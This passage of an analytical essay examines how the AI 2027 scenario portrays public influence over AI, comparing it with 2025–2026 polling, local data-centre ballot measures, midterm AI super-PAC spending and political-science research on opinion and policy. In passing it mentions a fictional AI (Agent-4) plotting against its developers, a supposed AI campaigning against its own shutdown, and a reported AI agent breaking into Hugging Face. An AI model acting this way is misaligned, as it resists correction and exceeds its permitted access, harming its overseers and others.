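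Adler's game let one person play everybody who works on AI safety. A Senate leader or a union federation would be easier to play than that, which weakens another objection designers might raise, that one player can't represent millions of people who disagree with each other. Exercises run in 2024 by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, show that a broader cast is practical. They were about a president who abuses power, and they had labour leaders and activists among the players and roles for Congress, the media and civil society. A seat wouldn't guarantee the public any influence, but if it kept losing, that would be much better evidence of its weakness than a game without it.

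### The view from inside the company

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain's researchers closely. It describes what the safety team suspects, how the team tests Agent-4 and what it writes in its memo. It gives half a sentence to the 10,000 people who march in Washington. When a story shows one group's reasoning but only another group's mood, readers will see the first group as the one that acts and the second as background.

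Telling the story from a different point of view could bring up decisions that AI 2027 leaves out, though it wouldn't change who votes on the Oversight Committee. A version set in a county planning office would have to show who approved OpenBrain's data centres, and one set in a senator's office would have to show what happened to the witnesses Congress subpoenaed in October 2027.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog made a related criticism, that scenarios "instantiate authority". Every concrete story makes assumptions about matters such as who may decide, who can overrule them and who will obey without being forced to, often without arguing for them. The reader wanted writers to set out who can act, when, and what they would give up by acting. In AI 2027, the White House can set up a committee through a contract, OpenBrain accepts the committee's decisions, and rival companies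 agree not to sue. Kokotajlo and colleagues do defend some of these assumptions in footnotes, including that Congress is weak. Friedman criticised AI 2040 on similar grounds.

The choice of a single leading company matters too. Max Harms of MIRI expected several American companies to race each other closely. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability.

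A close race between AI companies makes secrets harder to keep, because rivals release products to win customers and researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. Customers who dislike one company can also go to another. But stopping one company would not stop AI, so the public would need a law or an agreement that covered all of them. In AI 2027, the danger comes from a single company, so it is easier to hide but also easier to stop.

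### Can a story of helplessness make people helpless?

A forecast can affect what it predicts. If enough people believe that nobody can slow AI down, they may not try, and the forecast will then come true partly because they believed it.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, made an argument of this kind in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025. The essay doesn't mention AI 2027. It mainly criticizes company leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it. O'Sullivan argues that such warnings make these leaders seem indispensable and help them raise money. In this account, investors fund AI because AGI seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies, all of which makes AGI more likely.

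Ordinary people lose influence when they hear that the technology is too complicated for them and that slowing down would let a rival win. According to O'Sullivan, this produces "learned helplessness", a feeling that people can't shape technology democratically and must leave it to engineers. Attention also moves away from harms that voters and workers could do something about now, such as warehouse software that tracks workers' movements and bathroom breaks.

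O'Sullivan replies that people can decide whether the police should use a neural network without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. O'Sullivan proposes citizens' assemblies with real power over uses such as facial recognition, a say for workers in how software manages them, and a rule that developers must show a system is safe before releasing it. Unions have already negotiated clauses on management by algorithm and pushed for the right to audit the systems used at work.

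The argument fits AI 2027 only in part. Its authors don't sell AI, and they say in a footnote that they aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the story won't come true. O'Sullivan also treats superintelligence as a distant possibility whose predicted date keeps slipping. That complaint was reasonable about earlier decades but is weaker now, since Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier during 2026. If the danger is close, ignoring it won't give the public any more control.

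The point about helplessness doesn't depend on the date. AI 2027 gives readers many examples of people failing to affect AI, but no American example of ordinary people organising, making a demand and getting it. It shows readers who want to help that whistleblowers and Oversight Committee members are useful, but most readers can't be either. O'Sullivan's examples are much smaller, but people can copy them.

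Harms considered the worry that scenarios like AI 2027 might bring about a bad future. He agreed that people shouldn't assume they have to race or that agreements are impossible. But he thought forecasters should say what they believe, and he found the race ending far more believable than the slowdown. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it doesn't explain why a forecast should leave out the points at which people could step in, since an honest forecast would include those too.

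Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted readers to argue with their scenario rather than resign themselves to it. They asked critics to bet against them and to write rival scenarios, and wrote that Yitzi's was just what they had hoped for. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Most of the bets offered were essentially about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they would especially like bets on what would follow if one did happen. A bet on whether public pressure would stop a company from using its best model would qualify.

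Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the group's first priority is being correct, its second is explaining the ideas to a wide audience, and reaching powerful people is "maybe third". He also wrote that policy proposals should normally be published, or "submitted to the public". One reader complained that this was far too relaxed for people who expected disaster within a few years, and suggested starting an advocacy group and asking followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo answered that others were already doing advocacy and would probably do it better. This division of labour is sensible, but it means many people will read the scenario without ever seeing what the advocates are asking people to do.

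Nobody has shown that AI 2027 makes readers more passive. A fair test would give some readers the original scenario and others a version in which a public campaign succeeds, then compare how many in each group contact a representative. The evidence from its best-known reader, Vice President Vance, is mixed. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He may have concluded from the scenario that America has to race, or he may have already believed that and come to see a pause as at least conceivable after reading it.

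### Is the public in AI 2027 too angry?

Harms also criticised AI 2027 from the opposite direction. He expected most people to keep finding reasons not to take AI seriously, even after seeing very advanced models. He pointed out that when 20% of Americans in the scenario name AI as the country's biggest problem, the vast majority still don't. He also expected AI companies to be good at public relations, and thought that by 2028 a company like OpenBrain would have more admirers than critics. If Harms is right, AI 2027 exaggerates the public's resistance and gives people too much influence, even though it gives them little.

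Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24% and would get worse once people started losing their jobs. OpenBrain's −35% in July 2027 is only 11 points lower, so the forecast doesn't require a large change in opinion. But the reply addresses only half of the criticism, because Harms's point about not taking AI seriously concerns salience, not approval.

Philip of AI Explained, by contrast, thought AI 2027 had underestimated people's unhappiness about AIs that hack computers. Both critics could be right, since people might enjoy AI products in an ordinary month and still be furious for a few weeks after a frightening attack. Short bursts of anger would give the public influence over decisions made at the time, such as the committee's vote in October 2027, but little over a policy that takes years.

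Harms also raised the possibility that part of the public might take the AIs' side, which AI 2027 barely considers. He thought many people would come to see AIs as persons who deserve freedom and rights. An AI facing shutdown might then start a popular campaign for its own independence. In AI 2027, the public mostly pushes for a slowdown, but in this version a committee that wanted to switch off Agent-4 might face protesters who wanted to save it.

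### What if AI spreads slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with AI 2027 about much more than its characters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method takes less time than turning it into useful products, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, rules and caution slow adoption further.

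If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the public's influence doesn't depend on one vote. Thousands of employers, hospitals, schools and courts each decide whether to use AI and on what terms. Unions can bargain over some of these decisions, voters can influence others, and people can correct mistakes as they find them. A scenario built around one big decision will miss most of this, because no single hospital board's choice matters enough to the plot. Leicht also expects society to slow AI down, but through a backlash against rapid change, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the change itself will be slow.

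The two camps disagree less than they appear to. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of AI 2027's authors published a joint essay in Asterisk magazine. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

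They differ on whether a company could become enormously powerful before most of society had adopted its technology. In 2026, AI was speeding up AI research ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, which supports that scenario on the speed of research but doesn't settle how quickly hospitals or courts will change. In AI 2027, however, humans lose control before most such institutions have had time to change, so slow adoption protects the public only if the AI needs society's cooperation to gain power.

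## Have events since 2025 matched the scenarios' public?

AI 2027, published twenty months ago, places most of the public's anger in late 2027 and 2028. A low level of anger today therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows how far opinion would still have to move to match it.

| Item | In the scenarios | In reality, to December 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 10,000 people march in Washington in late 2026 (AI 2027) | A few hundred marched in London in February 2026 | Much smaller, at least early in the year |
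| Net approval of a leading AI company | −35% in July 2027 (AI 2027) | −24% for OpenAI in spring 2025 | Fairly close, but the real figure is old |
| Share naming AI as the top problem | 20% in October 2027 (AI 2027) | About 1% in September 2026 | Far below so far |
| Jobs | Turmoil for junior programmers in late 2026 (AI 2027) | Fewer young programmers in work, and more workers afraid | Good, though economists dispute the cause |
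| AI as an election issue | The top issue in 2028 (AI 2027 and AI 2040) | Behind the economy and democracy in November 2026 | Not yet |
| Data centres | No local campaigns (AI 2027) | Voters backed limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures | AI 2027 missed this |

### Why 73% and 1% can both be right

Polls in autumn 2026 found that most Americans were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Associated Press's own story, by Ortutay and Sanders under the same title, adds that the worry crosses party lines. The vast majority want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

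A week earlier, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself.

None of these questions measures approval of a company. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may use it every day, and may like a particular company for warning about the danger. A figure for concern also doesn't give net approval, because if 73% of people are concerned, the other 27% don't necessarily approve of anything. The only real company figure that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite is OpenAI's −24%, from before most of the events of 2026.

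Salience is a separate measure. Gallup's interviewers ask by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup (2026), the full results for 1–19 July, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration, and 11% each named the economy in general and the cost of living. People can name more than one problem, so the answers add up to 133%.

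Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which less than 0.5% of the 1,200 respondents named in July. That share rose to 1% in August and stayed there in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table.

This category may miss some people worried about AI. Gallup might count "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, and a complaint about a data centre's effect on electricity bills under the cost of living. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July, so that group can't include many people worried about AI.

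So nearly all of the 73% who are concerned about human survival would name something other than AI as the country's main problem. Politicians who look only at the 73% figure will overestimate how many votes AI can win or lose them.

### The forecast of 4%

In spring 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027. This is consistent with the 20% in their story if the 4% applies to the months before the October leak. They made the prediction while discussing AIs that can hack computers, which Agent-2 can already do in January.

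The two numbers are harder to reconcile if 4% is the average for the whole year. If the figure were 20% only in October, the other eleven months would have to average about 2.5%. If it stayed at 20% through December, the year's average would be 5% even if nobody named AI before October. The authors didn't say whether 4% is a yearly average, so anyone who wants to bet on the forecast would need to settle that first.

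The bet would also need more than one month of data. Gallup gives a margin of error of ±4 points for a sample of 1,200, but the margin is smaller for rare answers. If 4% of a sample that size gave an answer, the true share would probably be between about 2.5% and 5.5%. One poll would easily be enough to distinguish 4% from 20%, but not 3% from 5%.

Events in 2026 support the authors' forecast of how the public would react to AI hacking. Gallup's technology category was at 1% in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and back below 0.5% in May. The authors had expected companies to keep such abilities secret, but the reaction was weak even though Anthropic made them public.

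Their other reason was that Gallup's figure is hard to change. That is true of slow problems such as climate change. The category that combines it with the environment and pollution got 1% in July 2026. It is less true of sudden problems. The figure for immigration doubled from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, and the figure for war in the Middle East rose from less than 0.5% in February to 8% in April.

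So a jump to 20% within a month is possible, but AI would have to worry people as much as immigration did at its peak in 2026, and more than twice as much as a war that America was fighting. Even after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, the technology category was only at 1% in August and September. An AI that its own makers believe is plotting against them would be more alarming than the break-in, but Max Harms's view that most people will keep finding other things to worry about looks stronger than it did in 2025.

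### Fear for jobs

AI 2027 predicts turmoil among junior software engineers by late 2026, but early signs of it appeared sooner. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after the pandemic in the same period.

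Fear has spread further than job losses. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. This fits AI 2027, in which most of the anger must come from people who still have work. Most workers don't share this worry, so it could grow much further if job losses spread to other professions.

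### Where people have stopped things

The public has had its clearest successes against data centres. Gallup reported in May that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Strong opposition matters because a few hundred determined people can fill a council chamber.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Defiance, Conneaut and two other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centres outright. OpenBrain would need eighty 25-megawatt sites to draw the 2 gigawatts it uses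 in late 2025.

The 40-to-1 score overstates how united Americans are, because a measure usually gets on the ballot where opponents have already organised. Some of the Illinois questions were also only advisory. But polls also found opposition to data centres. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the network's exit polls found big majorities against having a data centre in their community.

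Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns, and Trapnell adds water and cooling noise. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise would probably vote against a noisy factory too. The motive doesn't matter for the pivotal test, because the data centre stays unbuilt either way, but it matters a great deal for what happens next. A company can win over neighbours who object to noise and bills by fitting quieter fans and paying for its own power station, and then carry on with the research.

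Residents had been stopping data centre projects well before the midterms. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Such projects may still go ahead later or elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, but the developer continued the project under county rules. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October but said it would look for another nearby.

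Public opinion was probably pivotal to the local decision in each of these places. Its effect on AI as a whole is much harder to see, since AI's speedup of AI research was ahead of AI 2027's schedule in late 2026. That could change if whole states block data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas, home to OpenAI's huge Abilene campus, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state tax break for data centres that may soon cost Texas $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had linked such giveaways to the closing of their schools.

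AI 2027 leaves all of this out. This is its biggest mistake about the public so far, and it was avoidable, because local campaigns were already blocking projects when the scenario came out.

### Laws in the states

State legislatures have also done more than the scenarios lead readers to expect. California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

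The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Public opinion may have influenced the Senate vote, but governors and attorneys general from both parties had also fought the ban to defend their own powers, and a senator could have sided with them without caring what voters thought of AI.

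### What AI money bought in the midterms

AI companies and their investors funded super PACs in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The money came from two rival camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its candidates therefore had help from an AI company, so their results are not a pure measure of public pressure.

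The two camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wants AI rules.

In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such spending inflates a committee's record. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super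 PAC, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

White's larger totals should be read with caution because they combine the crypto and AI industries. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. More than two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto, including most of the money spent in the best-known defeat, in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

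Party explains the losses of Republicans backed by AI groups in the 2026 midterms better than AI does. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, as Stan notes, including those whom Public First supported for wanting stronger safeguards. If AI had decided these races, Republicans backed by one camp should have fared differently from those backed by the other. Their losses therefore don't show that voters punished candidates for supporting AI, although the headline summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

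The polls support this. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, found most of them exhausted and exasperated by President Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). About four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), which left about three in ten for all other issues. In Gallup's pre-election survey, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

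Congressional staff had expected this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that only 6% of senior aides thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, while 93% picked the cost of living. They were right about the country as a whole, but the answer might have been different for rural districts in Ohio or Texas.

Legislators who want to regulate AI now have less reason to expect that heavy AI-funded advertising will end their careers, which may matter more than any single seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

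The new Congress also has tools that the last one didn't use. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the vote, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Congress also issues subpoenas in AI 2027, but they achieve nothing. Real legislators are starting a year earlier than those in the story, before anything like Agent-4 is known to exist.

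### Early positions for 2028

Neither party has yet won over most adults on AI policy. In a survey of 3,554 adults on 6–12 July, 51% said they agreed with neither party on the issue (Pew Research Center, 2026; dates and sample from Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). A candidate can therefore take almost any position on AI without contradicting what voters already believe about the candidate's party.

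Possible candidates have begun to take positions on AI, and they don't divide neatly by party. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed state limits on AI and data centres that December. Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom signed California's AI law after vetoing a stricter one, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data centres with Bernie Sanders in March 2026.

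No candidate in AI 2027's campaign offers to stop AI. That looks too uniform, because real politicians had proposed at least a partial stop two years before the story's Super Tuesday. AI 2040's candidates, who compete with increasingly bold plans, look more like the real ones. But AI is the biggest issue in AI 2040's election, and Gallup's figures give no reason to expect that by 2028 without a large shock.

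### Marches and attacks

Street protests against AI have been small. About 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. In February 2026 a few hundred marched past AI companies' offices in London, and MIT Technology Review called it one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever. AI 2027 describes a march of 10,000 people, dozens of times larger, but sets it about nine months later, so the comparison is a little unfair.

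People who dislike AI may have found better ways to oppose it than marching. A resident who wants to stop a data centre can vote on it or speak to the council that has to approve it, but people who fear superintelligence have no equivalent vote or council.

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The same month, someone fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Neither attack visibly changed a decision. Such attacks can make companies more secretive about where their staff live and work, and they give officials a reason to treat critics as a security problem. AI 2027 includes no such attacks, though the public anger it describes would make them likely.

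### Did the public move the White House?

National policy shifted quickly in autumn 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September the President and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) A task force followed on 4 October. By early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

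Public hostility to AI may have made it easier for the chief executives to speak up, but it probably wasn't decisive. They had several reasons that would have applied even if the public had loved AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked in July for an international effort to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face the same month. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals, so a chief executive who is worried about safety has to ask for rules that bind everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, suspected a commercial motive and called Amodei's later proposal for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself.

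Trump's shift is harder to explain. One reason to think public opinion caused it is that the Accord came five weeks before an election his party was losing. Congress was in a panic about AI, and 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards. Looking indifferent was a risk for Trump, and he could easily remove it with a signing ceremony.

However, the public's dislike of AI was not new. Seven in ten Americans had already opposed a local data centre in May, and months of pressure can't easily explain why a president changed course in fifteen days. The news from inside the industry did change in September, with the executives' call, the warnings from Anthropic staff and further reports of agents getting out of control. The Medicare breach became public on 24 September, five days before the signing. It may have added urgency, but it is unlikely to have started the talks, because six large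 companies could hardly have agreed on a text in five days.

The choice of people and terms also suggests that security fears and company influence shaped the task force. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. He would have had little reason to pick an intelligence chief if he mainly wanted to calm voters about their jobs. Relations with China may also have played a part, since the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI that month.

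The Accord commits companies to much less than poll respondents want. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors whom the companies hire and pay are not an independent standard, and the commitments aren't legally binding. Judging by the published deadlines, they also leave out jobs and electricity bills. They are weaker even than the measures Amodei later requested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which include mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training.

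Trump's actions after the election are also evidence against the view that fear of voters drove the shift. If it had, a heavy defeat should have pushed the shift further. But on 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The administration kept the Accord and set deadlines for it, but did not ask Congress for a law.

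The pattern resembles the creation of the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, where a scare from inside a company also leads the White House to make an agreement with industry, public anger adds to the pressure, and Congress gets no vote. Even if Americans had been indifferent to AI in September 2026, the incidents, the security fears and the executives' call would probably have produced some accord, perhaps after the election instead of before it. Nobody outside the White House can yet check this against memos or testimony. On the evidence so far, public opinion changed the outcome in dozens of towns but was at most a contributing cause in Washington.

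## How far does public opinion shape policy in a democracy?

The politics of 2025 and 2026 provides little evidence for judging the public in a fictional scenario. Political scientists have compared thousands of poll results with what governments did next, mostly in the United States, and they disagree less than the headlines about their work suggest.

### Does policy follow opinion?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, found 357 significant changes in Americans' answers to repeated poll questions between 1935 and 1979. They then checked whether policy had moved the same way about a year later. In about a third of the cases, policy hadn't moved. In the 231 cases where it had clearly moved, it went with opinion 66% of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. After opinion swings of 20 points or more, policy followed about nine times in ten. The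 match was closest for large, lasting changes on issues that people cared about.

A match between public opinion and policy doesn't prove that opinion made the difference, since the same event can move voters and officials together. In AI 2027, for example, the leak about Agent-4 frightens both groups. Page and Shapiro tried to address this problem by checking whether opinion or policy moved first, and concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They still warned against assuming that American government is always responsive to the public.

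Twenty years later, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published studies on this question. Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and the effect remained strong when researchers accounted for the activities of parties, interest groups and elites. It was stronger on salient issues.

These studies mostly cover issues on which politicians are being watched, because they start from polls and pollsters mostly ask about subjects in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between public opinion and policy outcomes across a broad range of them. Most decisions about AI in 2026 probably belong with the less prominent issues, because only about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. In the AI 2027 scenario,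 AI is a prominent public issue in October 2027.

### Whose opinion counts?

Thirty-one years after Benjamin Page's study with Shapiro, he and Martin Gilens reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the preferences of people at the middle of the income distribution, people richer than 90% of Americans, and 43 powerful interest groups.

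On their own, the average citizen's preferences predicted policy outcomes well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups. Once you know what those two groups want, knowing what the average citizen wants hardly improves your prediction. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

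If this is right, AI 2027 exaggerates the public's power by showing it having any effect at all. But the finding depends on separating the preferences of middle-income people from those of the rich, and the two groups usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 and the middle on 87, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be chance.

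The rich are more likely than the middle class to get the new policies they want. Changes that only the rich favoured were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle class favoured. In 67 of the middle class's 87 wins, a change it opposed was not adopted.

Bashir (2015) tested the statistical method on artificial data with the same overlap between the two groups' preferences as in the real data. He gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, but the method still estimated that they had essentially no influence in over a fifth of his trials. Bashir also points out that the full model explains less than 10% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what determines American policy is outside the model.

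Gilens defended the result in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), finding that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favoured become law. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. That is a good answer about government in general, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a scenario may depend on a single decision and those 20 outcomes could include the most important ones.

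### Why the data can't settle it

Gilens's earlier work seemed to confirm the finding with a different method, which looked only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows how this method can go wrong. An invented example with four proposals illustrates the problem.

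| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within each pair, 20 points more support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance. Across all four, however, proposals average a 40% chance whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. The poor therefore seem to have no influence, while the affluent still seem to have some. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

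The table's four rows fit two accounts of politics equally well. In one, only the affluent matter, and every ten points of their support adds five points to a proposal's chance of adoption. In the other, the two groups matter equally, but something else, such as business lobbying, adds ten points to the chance for proposals that the affluent happen to like more.

Enns found the same difficulty in the real data. When he applied Gilens's method to 1,000 simulated sets of proposals in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, the typical coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had reported. Correcting for the paradox didn't make the comparison reliable, because the corrected method showed influence for both groups even in simulations where only one had any.

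The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent prefer are still more likely to become law. Enns answered that this could reflect the wider political environment rather than politicians listening to the affluent. In their exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), they agree that the data don't cover the very rich. Gilens's "affluent" household had an income of about $155,000 in 2022 money, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn between them, so the data don't show how much influence someone like OpenBrain's chief executive would have.

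The data can be used to compare the public as a whole with organised groups, whose wishes differ more from the public's than those of richer people do. Enns found that policy followed both to a similar extent, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups. This comparison fits AI 2027 better than the debate about income does, because the public in that scenario competes for influence with a company and the security agencies rather than with richer people.

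The most useful finding for the scenarios may be that ordinary people often win by preventing change. Bashir calculates that even when 80% or more of middle-income Americans favour a change, it happens only 47% of the time. A data centre developer usually needs a permit, so residents who object win if the council does nothing. Agent-4, by contrast, is already running when the public hears of it, so people who object need someone to act.

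### Does security policy follow different rules?

A President can tell voters that they would agree with him if they had read his intelligence reports. Voters can't check this, and he can make the same argument for almost any decision about China. Public opinion might therefore influence security policy less than, say, pension policy. In one example Bashir mentions from Gilens's data, middle-income Americans often oppose foreign aid much more than the affluent do, and governments keep giving it because they find it useful.

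Military budgets respond to public opinion. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared what voters in each district thought about defence spending in 1980 with how their representatives voted in the first year of Ronald Reagan's military build-up. He estimated that the public's demand for more spending added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to the Pentagon's appropriation for 1982. Voters in this case were pushing for an arms race, and they could do the same with AI if they came to fear China more than they feared the technology.

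Representatives in Congress vote on budgets in public. Decisions to use force are closer to the choices in AI 2027, but they are harder to study because leaders may avoid unpopular wars without leaving any record that they considered them. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, avoids this problem by using experiments.

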